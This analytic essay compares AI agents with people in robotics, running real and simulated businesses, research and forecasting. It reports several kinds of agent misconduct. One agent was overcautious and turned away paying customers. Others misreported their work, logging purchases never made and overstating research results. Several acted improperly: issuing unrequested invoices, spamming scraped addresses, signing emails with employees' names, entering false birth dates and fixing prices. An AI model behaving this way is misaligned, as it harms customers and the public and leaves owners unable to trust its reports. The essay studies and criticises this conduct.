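Robots might lag behind humans because they lack inherited priors, have too little data, have poor hands and a poor sense of touch, or must be more reliable in homes than in demonstrations.

Poor grippers can't explain most of the failures in the BEHAVIOR contest. Human operators recorded the demonstrations by steering the same simulated robot, with its simple grippers, through the same tasks. If a person can make popcorn with that robot, its body is good enough and the fault lies in how it is controlled. However, the organisers chose tasks that the robot could do, and simulators simplify contact. The Ethernet plug example suggests that touch and precision matter more in the physical world.

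*Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) also points to control. It tested several systems on five of the contest's simulated tasks, with movement policies trained only on the contest's data. The π0.5 policy alone completed 7 of 100 attempts, while a system that added agents to direct the movement and handle failures completed 37. That improvement didn't require better hands or more demonstrations.

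There is also a strong case that scarce data holds robots back. The roboticist Ken Goldberg pointed out in 2025 that no collection of robot movements comes close in size to the text used to train a large language model. Variety seems to matter as well as quantity. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in simulated tests, practising a wider range of tasks made a policy better at tasks it had never practised. Physical Intelligence found a similar benefit from training on a wider range of homes.

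Data and priors are hard to separate, because a learner with better priors needs less data. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), agents learned six simulated household tasks from 128 practice attempts each. They saw still pictures of a successful attempt, but no recorded movements. With partial credit, they averaged 46.5 per cent on tasks that most earlier systems had failed, though individual scores ranged from 9 to 100. The general models behind such agents have already learned much about objects from text and pictures, and this knowledge seems to have replaced many demonstrations. In *RoboHarness* (2026), a person supplies the knowledge instead, by writing a procedure for each task that a general model carries out.

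Skills learned on earlier tasks can also serve as priors. When Wang and colleagues' agents started eight new tasks with a library of such skills, their programs succeeded 40 per cent of the time, compared with 21.3 per cent without it. Results improved on five tasks and didn't change on the other three. So priors matter, but these examples don't suggest that a machine has to inherit them. Infants' intuitive physics may still include something useful that current training leaves out.

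Reliability explains another part of the gap. The complete system in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* finished 45.4 per cent of its attempts at the 100 simulated BEHAVIOR tasks, with ten attempts at each. It succeeded at least once on 88 tasks, but on most of those it also failed some attempts. At that overall rate, a household that asked for ten chores a day would see five or six failures, and even a robot that was 99 per cent reliable would fail about once every ten days. How reliable a robot must be depends on the chore, because people forgive a dropped sock more readily than a pan left on the stove.

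Robots are often unreliable for mundane reasons, such as a change in viewpoint that wouldn't stop a person from picking up a cup. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) note in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* that earlier tests found policies more sensitive to the camera's viewpoint and the starting positions of the robot and objects than to lighting or background.

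A single large trial could separate these explanations. First, people who had never seen a home would steer the robot through its chores using only its cameras. If they failed, the robot's body would be the problem. If they succeeded, researchers would train two versions of a policy on recordings from 10, 100 and 1,000 other homes. Only one version would have built-in assumptions like those infants show, such as that hidden objects continue to exist. If both versions approached the human operators' success rate as the number of homes grew, scarce data would be the main cause, and premise 5 would depend on the price of collecting it. If the version without these assumptions levelled off far below the other, missing priors would be the better explanation. Repeating each chore 100 times in the same home would show whether the remaining failures were occasional slips or chores the robot couldn't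 do.

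## Running businesses and doing research without a set procedure

Open-ended tasks such as running a business or doing research are harder to check than making a bed, where anyone can see whether the robot has succeeded. They have an advantage as a test of premise 5, though, because people do much of this work on a computer, where clumsy hands and a shortage of recorded movements can't explain a machine's failures.

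Profit is the obvious score for a business, but it depends on when it is measured. Suppose a shop loses $2,000 in its first month, mostly on shelves and signs, and then earns $500 a month. It breaks even after five months and is $3,500 up after a year. Luck also matters in a short trial. A business that averages two sales every three days will make none in about 14 per cent of three-day periods, and at least four in another 14 per cent.

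A loss also means little unless we know how people would have done with the same money, time and tools. ARC-AGI-3 includes results from people who were paid to play the same games as the models. Hardly anyone who tests AI in business has made a similar comparison.

### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, published one of the largest trials, *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench), on 5 December 2026. MMM-Bench lists the sales and losses of 15 real online businesses. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each thought up and ran five of them.

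In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business started with $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting, a browser and email. Humans were not allowed to help, and the models could not send unsolicited messages to potential customers. They had to offer easy refunds, deliver within 24 hours and sell something that a customer couldn't get just by asking a chatbot. The businesses opened on 30 November and ran for 77 hours.

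| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

All 15 businesses lost money. Their losses totaled $2,742, not counting the cost of computation, which Andon Labs didn't publish. Astra came first without selling anything, largely because it spent only $65 per business on advertising. A model that spent nothing would have beaten it. Over such a short period, a ranking by profit reflects how little a model spent more than how well it can run a business.

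Claude's results look more like those of a struggling business. Its five businesses spent about $1,711 (their revenue plus their losses) to make 11 sales. That is $156 per sale, while the average sale brought in $63. Same Day Funeral Programs did worst. It took in $338 from two customers but lost $503, so it must have spent about $841. Some of this money presumably paid for setup, and a longer trial would have spread that cost over more sales. Neon's businesses spent about $1,410 and had one customer in total.

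### What people might have earned

Nobody gave people the same task, but the advertising figures allow a rough guess. All 12 sales came through Google's advertisements. According to Faisal, Claude turned 1.7 per cent of clicks into purchases, compared with about 4 per cent for typical advertising that people run. With the higher rate and the same average sale, Claude's revenue would have been

$698 × 4 ÷ 1.7 ≈ $1,642

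This is $944 more than Claude earned. Even if the extra orders had cost nothing to fill, the five businesses would still have lost about $69 combined, instead of $1,013. So a person with ordinary selling skills and the same budget might well have lost money too.

The gap in selling skill is probably real, since Claude's roughly 650 clicks would have produced about 26 sales at the typical rate. But that rate presumably includes established companies with familiar names, and a person's new website might not reach it. A person might also have chosen a better product, or sold it to acquaintances. A fair comparison would also include the cost of the person's time, which would be $600 for someone who worked 30 of the 77 hours at $20 an hour.

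A September trial had even worse results. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each received $300, an unlocked computer, a bank account and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. They earned nothing from customers. They spent about $360 of their combined $2,100 on the businesses, and their computation cost another $2,800, nearly eight times as much. If the ratio was similar in MMM-Bench, the true losses there were several times the published ones.

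The seven models attracted only 11 genuine visitors in total. Even if each visitor had a 4 per cent chance of buying, there would be no sales 64 per cent of the time. The lack of revenue is therefore poor evidence about what the models were selling. Their problem was reaching customers, which is also hard for a person with $300 and no reputation.

### From the office shop to a simulated year

Longer experiments show more improvement. In early 2025 Claude began running a small shop in the San Francisco office of its developer, Anthropic. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payments. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers by text message, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves.

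Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual products, and it refused requests for harmful ones. But it lost money, and Anthropic wrote that it would not hire Claudius. A customer offered $100 for six cans of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which sell for $15 online, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It quoted prices for metal cubes without looking up what they cost, so it sold them at a loss. It also charged $3 for a Coke Zero next to a fridge where employees could get one free.

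An employee questioned the 25 per cent staff discount because staff made up about 99 per cent of the customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced an end to discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. Like the models in the car wash questions, it had the relevant fact but didn't reliably act on it.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that the shop had become profitable by the end of 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5. Anthropic had also added reminders, links that let Claudius collect payment before ordering anything, and a second AI agent to act as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half, according to the article. Because the models, tools and management changed together, nobody can say how much each contributed. As with the harnesses in ARC-AGI-3, part of the improvement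 came from the software around the model.

One office's kiosk made a profit, but Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes a similar one that lost its $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal that December. The two Claude agents running it ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

Lukas Petersson, co-founder and chief executive of Andon Labs, thinks the simple version of the job is nearly solved. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, quotes him as saying of the office machine in June, "I don't actually think humans can do much better." Petersson has a stake in this view, since Andon Labs builds AI-run businesses and the software for them. The job is also narrower than running an ordinary shop, because the customers are all in one building and people do the physical work.

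Petersson acknowledged the limits in the same interview. About 25 Fortune journalists had tested an agent that was buying supplies for a conference. With dozens of requests at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they weren't. It then ordered everything the night before the event, and the goods arrived just in time.

Andon Labs' own simulation compares models much less favourably with people. In the simulation, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year, dealing with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and demands for refunds. The score is the money in the bank at the end, averaged over five runs. Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 in February 2026, and Gemini 3 Pro finished with just under $5,500. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000, about eight times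 as much as Opus.

However, the $63,000 is an estimate of what good play could achieve, and no person has earned it in a test. The original Vending-Bench, which Axel Backlund and Petersson described in 2025, included one human player, who had five hours and no preparation and finished with $844. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged about $2,200 over five runs, though not every run went well. One player is a very weak baseline, but the gap between $844 and $63,000 suggests that ordinary people, who are the subject of the sceptic's argument, may fall far short of the best strategy.

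More recent models have done better, though in a different version of the test. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports an average of $11,182 for Claude Opus 5 when it competed with two other models on the same street. Rivals take customers and push prices down, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the $8,000 or the $63,000.

### A café and a shop with human staff

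In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm run by an AI agent called Mona. AP's *The barista is human* (2026) reports that people make the coffee and Mona, which uses Google's Gemini, handles nearly everything else. By May the café had taken in more than $5,700 but had less than $5,000 left.

Mona did some of the work well. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* describes how Mona read the lease, listed urgent jobs such as registering the food business, and hired two baristas. It sold 300 prepaid coffees for $952, or about $3.17 each, to a customer who wanted to give them away, and charged a start-up $317 to name a pastry after the company for three months. The café also passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities, according to Lichtenberg.

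Mona's purchases were much worse. It ordered 120 eggs, although the café has no stove. When the baristas said they couldn't cook the eggs, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs on another order, 22.5 kilograms of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Fresh tomatoes had been spoiling, and tinned ones keep longer. The baristas displayed Mona's strangest purchases, including 6,000 napkins, on a shelf for customers.

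A new human manager can also buy too much, but would have noticed the missing stove on the first day. Mona has no body and gets all its information from what people photograph, measure or tell it. Some of its mistakes may come from not being in the kitchen, and a person managing a café by email from another country would make a few of them too. Tinned tomatoes in a sandwich are harder to explain this way, because anyone who has eaten a sandwich can see the problem without being in the kitchen.

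A San Francisco shop run by an agent called Luna has also lost money, about $13,000 according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Luna calculated that the shop needed to earn around $500 a day to break even. Half of that goes to the rent of $7,500 a month. People at Andon Labs chose the premises and signed the lease, so not all of the loss is Luna's doing.

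### Which mistakes a simple rule would prevent

These failures have several different causes, and only some are the kind that human heuristics prevent.

| Cause | Example | Rule that would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Lost memory | Mona placed ten orders with one supplier in 48 hours | Keep one list and order on fixed days |
| Poor judgement of demand | Luna stocked too many kinds of scented candle | Buy a few and reorder what sells |
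| Lack of access or legal standing | Mona has no Swedish digital identity | None |
| Excessive caution | Astra turned away customers it could have served | Take the order and refund it if you fail |
| Improper conduct | Qwen 3.8 billed strangers for work they hadn't requested | Charge only for what someone has ordered |

Lost memory is probably the easiest problem to fix. Mona wasted $106 on delivery across ten orders. According to PYMNTS, Mona also missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times and had to pay for emergency groceries. One lot arrived at 5 a.m. and brought a barista in on a day off. A shared list and a calendar would have prevented most of this. But written notes help only if they are accurate, and the conference agent wrote down purchases it had never made. People avoid that mistake by ticking off an item only once they have it.

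Judging demand is harder. A shopkeeper can limit the damage from a bad guess by buying a few of each item, but still has to decide what to try first, and people draw on years of shopping for that. Claudius could have avoided some of its errors without such knowledge. It turned down an $85 profit on the Irn-Bru, and it would not have lost money on the metal cubes if it had followed the rule "never quote a price before checking the cost." In the second phase, its instructions required it to look up costs and delivery times before making an offer.

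An agent can also change course too quickly to learn anything. In Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, the model had 24 hours to expand an existing phone app. It changed the price six times in the last 12 hours and finally made the app free. The app gained only five users in the whole trial, so no price was in place long enough to produce useful evidence. Someone who satisfices would have picked a reasonable price and kept it.

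Lack of access results mostly from law and website design. Vedomosti's *ИИ научился увольнять* (2026) reports that many of the companies Mona dealt with asked for BankID, the digital identity that Swedes use to sign contracts. Mona couldn't have one, so it took a three-year fixed-price electricity contract instead of looking for the cheapest supplier. The phone-app agent couldn't get past websites' checks for automated visitors. It asked the founder of a patient support group to post on its behalf, and the founder agreed. A person without identity papers would face many of the same obstacles, so these failures shouldn't count as support for premise 5.

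Whether caution is a fault depends on what the owner wants. Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of its businesses, and asked for human help 21 times in a trial that offered none. It also interpreted the 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it rejected paying customers. An owner who wants sales would find this useless, but a company's lawyers might prefer it to Neon's approach. Neon completed tasks that the other models passed to a human, and twice entered a made-up date of birth on a form, which Claude refused to do. In Bottleneck Labs' trial, one model chose to sleep for more than 40 of its 72 hours, so some of the inactivity there was unrelated to caution.

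Improper conduct is the most worrying cause because it harms other people. Qwen 3.8 sent 50 invoices totaling $12,350 for software checks that the recipients had not requested. Bottleneck Labs stopped the run and cancelled all the invoices. Grok 4.5 collected email addresses from a forum for job seekers and, according to one of them, wrote about three times a day. In Stockholm, Mona signed emails to the alcohol licensing office with an employee's name because it expected officials to answer a person faster. After someone told it to stop, it used another employee's name.

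The models already knew the relevant rules. In its recorded reasoning, Qwen considered whether an unsolicited invoice was too aggressive, then decided it was a legitimate way to sell. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes similar rationalising in Claude Fable 5, which behaved worse in the simulation than the earlier Opus 4.8. The simulation tells models to do whatever it takes to maximise their balance, which explains some of the price-fixing there. Mona received no such instruction about the licensing office. People can also talk themselves into fraud, but most have a strong sense of embarrassment and a reputation to protect.

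Most of these rules fit in a sentence, which is the important point for premise 5. A machine can easily get them from text or from its operators, and the office shop improved after people added some. A sceptic can reasonably reply that operators wrote those rules after seeing the mistakes, and that in open-ended work the next mistake is usually one nobody has listed. A competent shopkeeper doesn't need a separate rule about eggs and stoves. The agents still don't reliably check whether a purchase makes sense, and longer lists of rules may not fix that.

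### Inventing a training method

This difficulty is greater in research, where people try to find something nobody has written down. In October 2026, Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which tested whether models could invent an AI training method as good as one people had recently developed. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the human method. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Fable achieved 2 per cent.

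For example, if the human method had reduced the cost of a training run from $100 to $60, Sol's method would have reduced it to $94 and Fable's to $99.20. Both models also wrote reports that overstated their results. This is a serious fault in a researcher because a manager who reads the report may spend far more money on an idea that barely works.

Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the problem. They already had information about the human method, so their results are better evidence of whether they can carry out an idea than of whether they can invent one.

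The human baseline here is unusually demanding because Epoch AI chose a method that had worked, leaving out researchers who tried other ideas in the same period and made no progress. A typical researcher with the same budget might also have achieved little. The test is good evidence that these models couldn't replace the most successful researchers on a problem of this kind, but it doesn't measure how they compare with the rest.

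### Forecasting as a test of judgement

Forecasting has no set procedure for reaching a good answer, but it is easier to score because events eventually settle each question. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares professional forecasters with bots, which are AI models plus software for finding and weighing information. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, from December, covers questions from May to August. A team of ten professionals finished 0.26 points per question ahead of a team of the ten best bots, which is a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, down from 20 points a year earlier.

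Metaculus scores such comparisons on a logarithmic scale. On a yes-or-no question, a lead of 20 points corresponds to giving the correct answer about 22 per cent more probability, such as 61 per cent instead of 50. A lead of 0.26 points corresponds to 50.13 per cent instead of 50.

This is strong evidence against the idea that machines can't acquire human judgement. Professional forecasters are much better than most people, and predicting elections or prices needs the same kind of broad knowledge as predicting what customers will buy. Yet the businesses in MMM-Bench had almost no customers. One likely reason is that a forecasting question is already written, with a deadline and a definite test of success, whereas Mona had to think of asking whether the café had a stove. Roitblat's distinction between well-structured and ordinary problems fits these results better than a general lack of judgement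 does.

### Paid projects and longer tasks

Freelance work lies between these extremes, because a client describes the job but leaves the method open. In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues built the Remote Labor Index from 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in areas such as architecture, animation and game design. The typical project had taken about 11.5 hours and cost $200. Judges compared an agent's work with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. As of October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. That result is a poor guide to the models of December 2026, but the comparison with freelancers provides a human baseline, which the business trials lack.

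The research group METR measures progress by the length of the tasks. Thomas Kwa and colleagues there timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and worked out how long a task each model could complete half the time. In early 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet's figure was about 50 minutes, and the figure for the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Three more doublings over 21 months would give

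50 × 2³ = 400 minutes

or nearly seven hours by December 2026. Models have done at least that well, since the best of them now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Completing such a task half the time is very different from running a shop for a day. METR's tasks mostly have clear goals that a computer can check, and the models did worse on messier ones. In 2025, the tasks a model could complete 80 per cent of the time were only about a fifth as long as those it could complete half the time. Also, nobody marks a shop's work and then restarts it, so an early mistake, such as signing a three-year electricity contract, stays with the business.

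Recent tests show that AI models can do professional work but are still unreliable. IBTimes UK reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 per cent of questions about real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts. If the questions were equally hard and the errors unrelated, it would answer about 91 per cent correctly on any one attempt. Astra also beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a set of professional assignments with several steps, at about a twentieth of the cost per task. In both tests, someone had already decided what needed doing. When Astra had to decide what to sell and whom to sell it to, it found no customers, while Claude, which scored lower on the assignments, found 11.
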